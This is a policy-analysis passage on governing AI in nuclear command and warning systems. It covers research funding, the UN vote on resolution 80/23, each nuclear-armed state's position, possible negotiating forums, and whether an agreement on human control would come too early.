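The grant most directly concerned with AI in nuclear operations pays for Firebreaks, a project led by the Arms Control Association. In September 2025, Carnegie's board approved $500,000 over 24 months, so the work should continue until about autumn 2027. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* says the partners consider earlier recommendations on AI's risks in nuclear operations tentative and scattered.

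The partners will first gather specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations to draw up a list of specific measures. They will then use table-top exercises to judge whether these would work in the United States. Finally, experts on other countries' nuclear forces will consider whether the same measures would suit them. The European Leadership Network will help mainly with this last stage. The network names the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as the third partner, while Carnegie named the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment in its announcement.

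Putting American conditions first is practical because far more information about US forces is public, but a measure that suits a country with many independent sensors may not suit Pakistan, which has much less time to assess an attack. If the foreign experts see the list of measures only after the American exercises, they may have little chance to change it.

### How small the sums are

The United States spends far more on nuclear command and warning systems than private funders spend on studying them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2025) estimated that US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion between 2025 and 2034. Of this, $79 billion, or about $900,000 an hour, would go to modernizing command, control, communications and early warning. The table compares this hourly rate with the published research sums. Some rows overlap because Firebreaks is one of Carnegie's seven technology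 projects and the Perry World House grant is part of the consortium's first round.

| Research funding | Announced | Sum | Time the US would take to spend as much on modernizing NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry World House, US-Chinese measures | January 2026 | $385,000 | 26 minutes |
| Training programme on AI and nuclear policy | December 2025 | $400,000 | 27 minutes |
| Firebreaks | September 2025 | $500,000 | 33 minutes |
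| Future of Life Institute grant, several subjects | September 2024 | $1.5 million | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Carnegie, seven technology projects | October 2025 | $3.2 million | 3½ hours |
| British Nuclear Deterrence Fund, all subjects | September 2024 | £3.3 million | About 5 hours |
| Consortium's first round, all subjects | January 2026 | $5.44 million | 6 hours |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a study costs less than a satellite and the modernization budget must itself include a good deal of testing, whose results stay secret. But the gap means that lack of money is a poor excuse for a nuclear-armed government for not funding this research. Worldwide spending on nuclear weapons reached $118.8 billion in 2025, according to campaigners' figures in ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026).

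Private funding shrank just as interest in AI was growing. The MacArthur Foundation, which had recently supplied about half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security, made its last grants in the field in 2022 as part of a final $30 million programme. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that MacArthur withdrew because its board saw "no longer a line of sight" to its goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating stockpiles by 2025. The board did find significant evidence that the grants had worked in other ways.

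Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after allowing for new funders such as Longview. The Carnegie consortium's $10.2 million over two years comes to about that much, but some of it is from funders who were already active, so it does not fill the whole gap. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals in the consortium's first round at more than $68 million, about 12 times what the consortium awarded. A second round closed in May 2026 and offers up to $1 million per project.

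### Joint research by rivals

Several proposals would bring specialists from rival states together. McDonnell and colleagues recommend that the US government study the basic causes of AI risk with other governments, companies and universities. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) includes $350,000 for the US National Academy of Sciences to hold unofficial talks with Russian experts. These are mostly plans for talks, and none is yet a joint experiment by scientists from rival states.

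Scientists from rival nuclear powers have gone further before, with mixed results. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. Within months, data from new American underground tests suggested that the network would be worse at telling explosions from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The governments then argued for years about inspections, and the test ban they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

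A later experiment was more successful. In 1988 American scientists took their own equipment to Kazakhstan to measure a Soviet nuclear explosion, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Two years later the governments agreed on rules for verifying a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and finally ratified it. The experiment helped because both governments wanted the treaty by then and the remaining dispute was largely about measurement.

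Cooperation between laboratories was useful but fragile. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons scientists worked together to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium from theft. American and Chinese laboratories began a smaller exchange and demonstrated equipment for the same purpose in Beijing in 1998. The exchange ended the following year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs. Similar accusations could easily end a joint project on military AI.

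An experiment on automation bias would avoid some of this danger. American and Chinese researchers could agree on a fictional warning system and a set of false alarms. Each side would then test its own volunteers, preferably retired officers, and share only the average results. Both could learn which displays help people notice a mistake without revealing how their real systems work. Governments may find this easier to accept than a rule. Perry World House observes that states want to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology, and a joint experiment would not limit those options.

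### What a study could be worth

Economists measure the value of information by comparing the decision a government would make without a study with the one it would make after seeing the result. As an example, suppose that a government is about to field AI warning software. All the numbers here are assumptions. Sound software would bring benefits worth $400 million more than it costs, while software with a hidden fault would do $1 billion of harm. Engineers put the chance of a fault at 20 per cent. The expected value of fielding the software without a study is:

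0.8 × $400 million − 0.2 × $1 billion = $120 million

This is positive, so the government would go ahead. Now suppose that a study would find 80 per cent of faults but would also wrongly condemn sound software 10 per cent of the time. If the government cancelled the software whenever the study reported a fault, the expected value would be:

0.8 × 0.9 × $400 million − 0.2 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $248 million

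The study adds $128 million in value, so it would be well worth $10 million. It would still be worthwhile if waiting for the result cost another $50 million.

Other assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If the chance of a fault were only 5 per cent, the same study would add $2 million, less than it costs. The study's value also depends on whether officials act on a bad result. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that they would, its value would fall from $128 million to about $13 million. Before paying for a study, a funder should therefore ask who will use it and when that person has to decide.

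The figure for harm is the hardest to defend. If a nuclear war would cost $100 trillion, a fault that raised the yearly chance of one by 1 in a million would account for the whole $1 billion in expected harm over ten years. Nobody could measure such a small change, and money is a crude measure of so many deaths. The method is better for deciding which study to fund first than for proving that any study is worth a particular sum.

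### Objections to relying on research

Research takes time, and a government that dislikes a proposed rule can delay it by asking for another study. The report by McDonnell and colleagues covers work from October 2021 to February 2022 but came out in April 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) has asked Congress to create a commission on innovation in nuclear security. The commission could set research priorities, but it could also give Congress a reason to put off action until it reports.

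Longview's approach is to pay for proposals in advance so that they are ready when a government is willing to act. This helps when politics causes the delay, but when the cause is a lack of knowledge, it is better to decide what is allowed in the meantime. The armed forces have a reason to finish a study quickly if they can't field the system until it is done, and a reason to delay it if they can. Some measures, such as a promise never to automate a launch, need no further research.

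Secrecy limits who can learn from a study. UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* quotes a minister as saying that research on the risks of AI in sensitive uses "is underway", but he named no projects. Secret research can still stop a faulty British system, which is very valuable, but it cannot reassure Russia or warn Pakistan about a fault that its software might share with Britain's. Publishing only the test methods would reduce this problem.

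Funders can also influence conclusions, most obviously by choosing the questions. The British fund exists to support policy on nuclear deterrence, and it is meant for research "aligned with the priorities of His Majesty's Government". The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* lists "challenging nuclear deterrence theory" among the aims of its final grants, so a researcher who doubted that deterrence works would have had a better chance there. The Future of Life Institute also has its own views, and called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023. None of this shows that any funder changed a finding, and the Federation of American Scientists states that its report does not necessarily reflect its funders' positions. But when a few organizations supply most of the money, questions that don't interest them may go unstudied, and having several funders with different aims protects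 against this better than a disclaimer does.

The hardest objection to answer is that research could produce dangerous findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025) describes a two-year study, with the British American Security Information Council, of how well new technologies can track mobile missiles on land and nuclear forces at sea. Publishing a finding that tracking was impractical could calm fears of a first strike, but the details of a combination of sensors and software that worked would help an attacker.

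Security researchers who find a flaw in commercial software usually warn the manufacturer before they publish. An American think tank could hardly give the Chinese or Russian missile forces the same warning. It could publish its general conclusion and withhold the details, but the conclusion alone might alarm a rival. Publishing only reassuring results would not work for long either, because rivals would start to treat silence as bad news. Researchers and funders should therefore agree, before they know the results, on what they will publish.

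## Which governments would agree, and where

Governments may refuse a measure even if research shows that it would make nuclear war less likely. Political feasibility depends on whether a state would gain from the measure, whether domestic politics would let its leaders accept it, and whether they could expect rivals to comply. A ban on automatic launch does well on all three criteria in most countries, but a ban on attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) does badly on the third because a state could gain an advantage by breaking it during a war.

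The legal form of a measure also affects whether leaders can accept it. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, but a president can make a political commitment alone. The next president can drop it just as easily, so rivals have less reason to rely on it.

The best public evidence of where governments stand is their votes on the 2025 UN resolution on human control over NC3 (resolution 80/23) and the reasons they gave for them. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but several governments made the same complaint and then voted differently from one another, which helps show how much the complaint mattered.

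### The vote on resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly's record lists Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the draft's sponsors. Mexico began consultations in July 2025. When it introduced the draft to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, it stressed that the text would create no new process and cost the UN nothing, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

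The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows that six of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Pakistan, India and China abstained.

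This is odd, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States had been making much the same promise since 2022. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which it gave on behalf of all three, repeats the promise and objects that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection is partly fair, because the resolution's preamble mentions opportunities for AI to help with disarmament and its verification, but not opportunities for it to catch false alarms.

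However, Australia and Switzerland made a similar complaint but voted yes, and Japan and India made it but abstained, so the complaint is probably not the whole reason for a no vote. RSIS infers that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. ORF, an Indian think tank, similarly suggests in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) that they wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. That explanation fits the text better, because the resolution urges governments to publish doctrines and report on how they carry them out, neither of which the 2022 promise required.

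Mexico had already weakened the draft to win support. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Weakening it further would probably not win over the states that voted no. They might more readily accept similar wording that they had negotiated among themselves.

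The UN General Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for autumn 2026. The First Committee met that October and approved a Japanese-led resolution on nuclear disarmament by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). No committee decision on AI in nuclear command appears to have become public by early December, so the 2025 vote is still the clearest guide to governments' positions.

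### What each nuclear-armed state might accept

The United States now objects to making AI rules at the UN, whatever the rules contain. In 2024 it voted in the First Committee for a broader resolution on military AI. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records only North Korea and Russia as voting against. A year later, under President Trump, the United States opposed the follow-up resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes a US warning about "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, report that the US delegation also called attempts to decide the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

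The same administration renewed its promise to keep a human in the loop in May 2026 and agreed to a dialogue on AI with China that September. It therefore seems willing to make commitments on its own or with one rival. It is less confident that rivals would keep theirs, and told the First Committee that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control. A short bilateral statement is easier to win domestic support for in Washington than any UN process.

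Russia gave the fullest reasons for voting no. It said that states should discuss AI in nuclear forces as part of strategic stability, mainly among nuclear-armed states. It also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. The objection about definitions has some merit, but similar disputes have slowed the UN talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that those seemingly technical disagreements reflect how broad or narrow each state wants the rules to be. Agreed definitions would therefore remove one of Russia's stated objections but might not change its vote.

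Russia's wish to treat AI as part of strategic stability could make an agreement harder to reach. Russian governments have long used that term to bring American missile defences into nuclear talks, and the United States is now expanding those defences under the Golden Dome programme. If Russia makes limits on missile defence a condition of an AI agreement, the agreement will probably fail in Washington, even if both governments support its AI provisions.

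China is closer to agreeing. It agreed in writing with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and it abstained on resolution 80/23, which Russia opposed. It is much less willing to disclose information. Explaining its vote on a different nuclear resolution in October 2025, China said that transparency should be voluntary and account for differences in states' forces, policies and security, and that the states with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. A smaller force depends more on concealment to survive an attack, so China would gain less than the United States from detailed declarations about warning and command systems. It could more easily accept another pledge or a hotline.

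Britain and France do not share the American objection to the UN. Bruun and colleagues note that both co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI that the United States opposed. They therefore seem to object specifically to outside scrutiny of their nuclear forces. They could readily join a statement by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, especially one that repeated the words they used in 2022. Disclosure would be harder for Britain, whose ministers refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command even with Parliament.

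India told the First Committee in November 2025 that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, and its foreign secretary repeated the pledge in Geneva three months later. India abstained because it thought AI might improve NC3 and did not want to stigmatize a whole technology. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, but argues that a rigid doctrine would be too risky while India faces both China and Pakistan. An agreement with Pakistan alone would not constrain China.

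Pakistan considered the resolution too narrow. According to RSIS, it complained that the text left out nuclear risks from AI outside NC3 and ignored differences in how states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. The complaint makes sense because Pakistan's conventional forces are weaker than India's, and it has more to fear from AI-guided missiles near its command centres than from Indian launch software. Pakistan also joined 41 other states in September 2025 in calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. It would gain most from limits on conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces, but India has the least reason to accept those limits.

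Israel and North Korea are the least likely to join an agreement. Both spoke about other nuclear resolutions on 30 October 2025, but neither mentioned the one on AI. Israel would have to acknowledge its arsenal before promising how to control it. North Korea said that its nuclear-armed status was irreversible, and its fear of losing its leadership in a first strike gives it a reason to keep automatic retaliation available. An agreement that required both countries to join would probably never take effect.

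Measures that need verification face a further difficulty. Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientific experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, and in the First Committee France and India voted for it, but Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States cited the cost. Russia objected to designing verification methods before states had negotiated a specific agreement, and said it would disregard work done without its experts. For now, the two countries with the largest arsenals would have to work out any methods for checking AI between themselves.

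### Where they could make a deal

No single forum has both the right members and a good record. The table compares the main forums by how many of the nine nuclear-armed states can take part and how each forum makes decisions.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed participants | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese talks | 2 | Both governments must agree |
| P5 process | 5 | All five must agree |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conferences | 5 | Consensus of all parties |
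| UN General Assembly | 9 | Majority vote, not binding on states |
| Geneva exchange on military AI, June 2026 | Open to all 9, but the US stayed away | Discussion only |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Varies | Each government chooses whether to endorse the text |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 8, all except North Korea | Consensus |

The US-Chinese talks have the best record on this subject because they produced the only joint written promise by two nuclear rivals to maintain human control. They are also fragile, since the 2024 talks on AI had no second round under the next US administration and the new incident channel is still unproven. An agreement between the United States and China also would not bind Russia.

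The P5 process, in which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have met since 2009, would include Russia and nearly meet its demand that nuclear-armed states discuss the matter first. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends that the five develop a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents and the handling of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. They could start by adopting the sentence that the United States and China agreed on in 2024. If Russia refused even that, its complaint about the General Assembly would look like an excuse.

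China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have agreed on general principles before. In January 2022 they jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and repeatedly made nuclear threats during the war, so a joint statement is weak evidence of restraint. A joint statement on AI could still give officials in each government a common text to cite when someone proposes automating a step in the launch process.

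The NPT offers a much larger audience but is a poor place to negotiate. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. According to Perry World House, it could not agree on an outcome even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Any wording on AI would have needed the consent of the four recognized nuclear-weapon states that had opposed resolution 80/23. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and India firmly rejects commitments based on it. The review conferences are more useful for reporting. Russia, for example, included human control in its 2026 national report.

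No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so members can keep the subject on the agenda even if the nuclear-armed states object. However, a majority can adopt a text without the support of any government it is meant to restrain. The Security Council has held several debates on AI, but any of its five permanent members could block a resolution.

The Geneva exchange of 15 to 17 June 2026 was the first UN meeting devoted to military AI in general. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants mostly discussed conventional warfare, although many stressed that people must make decisions on nuclear use. They considered ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges. Russia opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. The exchange may help diplomats from smaller countries learn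 the subject, but it could not produce a nuclear agreement because the United States did not attend.

The summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, let willing governments move ahead without the others. Support for them among the main powers has declined. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action, but China did not endorse the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which included the promise of human control over nuclear weapons. Neither country signed the declaration from the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, and only about a third of the governments present did. The summits can still produce useful practical advice for armed forces that want it, for instance on testing decision-support software.

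The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which do not cover nuclear command, show how little may be agreed when the main military powers must all consent. In November 2026, a review conference agreed only to keep discussing possible rules for two more years. Around 100 countries had backed regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Adding nuclear command to these talks would give those three governments another reason to delay.

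South Asia would need its own channel. India and Pakistan already notify each other of ballistic missile tests and exchange lists of nuclear installations every January, and they have continued to do so through several crises. They could also promise that no automated system will launch a nuclear weapon, without joining the NPT or discussing how their warning systems work.

### Calls from outside the nuclear-armed states

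More than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers, religious leaders and others met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war, and on 16 July 2026 they adopted the Rome Declaration. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls for fail-safe reviews, better crisis communications and more time for leaders to decide.

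The treaty proposal leaves the hardest question open, because every government would describe its own integration as careful. The European Leadership Network thinks the proposal deserves serious consideration but would take time to negotiate, and recommends voluntary measures in the meantime. Its minimum standard is more specific than the declaration. Leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A government could check whether a command post meets these requirements. The declaration's call for fail-safe reviews is its most practical part because each state can hold one without waiting for others.

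At the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in early December 2026, the parties also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use* reports that the 75 parties, 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty, and 46 observers took part. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

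Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway, citing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that expanded compensation for victims of nuclear tests. The timing makes some influence plausible. But both steps help people harmed by tests decades ago, many of whom can vote and have lawyers in those countries. Changing how a state handles missile warnings would affect its current operations, and no comparable group is asking for it.

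Outside pressure has more directly affected what governments will say on record. The vote on resolution 80/23 led France, the United Kingdom and the United States, under Trump, to repeat their promise jointly, and led India to state its position. Russia, which had complained that such declarations were premature, made its own the following spring. The sequence does not prove that the resolution caused these statements, but a government that has to explain a no vote has a reason to say what it does support.

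States without nuclear weapons could also ban a practice among themselves and hope that the norm spreads, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. Bjertén and Varella describe how Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since moved to leave that treaty because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on AI in nuclear command would start from a weaker position, since none of its likely members would have a nuclear command system to regulate.

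A few American allies have more leverage because they help run the warning network. Canada is a partner in NORAD. Australia, which voted for the resolution, hosts a ground station at Pine Gap that relays data from US early-warning satellites. These governments could ask how AI will process data from their territory and whether an officer will still see the original readings. Asking privately would avoid Washington's objection to UN rules and might achieve more than another declaration.

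### Is it too early for an agreement?

Russia is not alone in thinking that governments should understand military AI better before they make rules for it. The technology changes quickly, so a rule written for current models might soon be useless or forbid something valuable. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organizations can design regulations. Unlike Russia, they conclude that arms control should anticipate the technology. But that speed is also the main reason to doubt that negotiators could keep up.

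States also have selfish reasons to wait. Perry World House lists their desire to stay flexible in the early stages of adoption as an obstacle to agreement, citing *The Opacity Trap* (2026), an article by the political scientist Justin Key Canfil on why states delay governing new technologies. A government that does not yet know what AI can do for its nuclear forces cannot tell what it would give up by signing an agreement.

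Canfil's *Controlling Tomorrow* examines agreements since 1850 that restricted technologies in advance, including weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. It finds that such control appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose an early lead. If this is right, the United States would accept limits on AI that tracks mobile missiles only if it expected China to have equally good tracking soon. The argument applies much less to automatic launch, which gives the leading state no advantage it would want to protect.

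Perry World House thinks people often overstate the problem of speed. Armed forces have to fit a new technology into their training, doctrine and routines before they gain much from it, which takes far longer than developing a model. An agreement reached now would therefore apply to military capabilities that will still be taking shape for years.

This argument is convincing for missile-warning and launch equipment, which armed forces test for years and replace slowly, but less so for the staff work around it. The analyst whose false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship used a chatbot, which required no new command system. Governments probably have several years to agree on what machines may do in the launch process, but much less time to influence how officers use commercial models to prepare advice.

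Careful wording can reduce the danger of agreeing too early. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that trying to remove all ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. A promise about "neural networks" might not cover whatever replaces them, whereas a promise that no automated system will start a launch would. A durable text would leave the type of technology open but specify what a person must do. The US-Chinese statement of 2024 is flexible enough to last for decades, but it would allow software to draft every option the president sees.

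A promise about automatic launch need not wait for a successor to New START, because it would not require China, Russia and the United States to agree on how many weapons each should have. New numerical limits would require that agreement, and Perry World House doubts that governments can adapt arms control designed for two superpowers to three large nuclear powers. The end of New START in February 2026 does strengthen the case for waiting in one respect, because it left the United States and Russia without a treaty to which they could attach rules on AI. It also ended the commission in which their officials were supposed to settle disputes about strategic weapons, although Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

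The treaty's expiry also gives governments less time than the slow pace of military adoption suggests. Without agreed data exchanges and inspections, each side depends more on its own satellites and analysts to judge what the other is building. This creates a strong incentive to use AI to sort images and track missiles, which may alarm the rival being watched.

The US rejection of global AI governance makes a worldwide agreement unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029. The US changed its vote on military AI within a year of the last change of government and could change it back. Supporters of a global agreement might therefore wait, but by then the armed forces will have bought more software and built procedures around it, so limits will be harder for them to adopt. The rejection is a much weaker reason to delay a deal with China or among the P5, since the administration has kept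 making commitments outside the UN. Under such a deal, the governments could review every two years whether new uses of AI require additions to the list of steps reserved for people.
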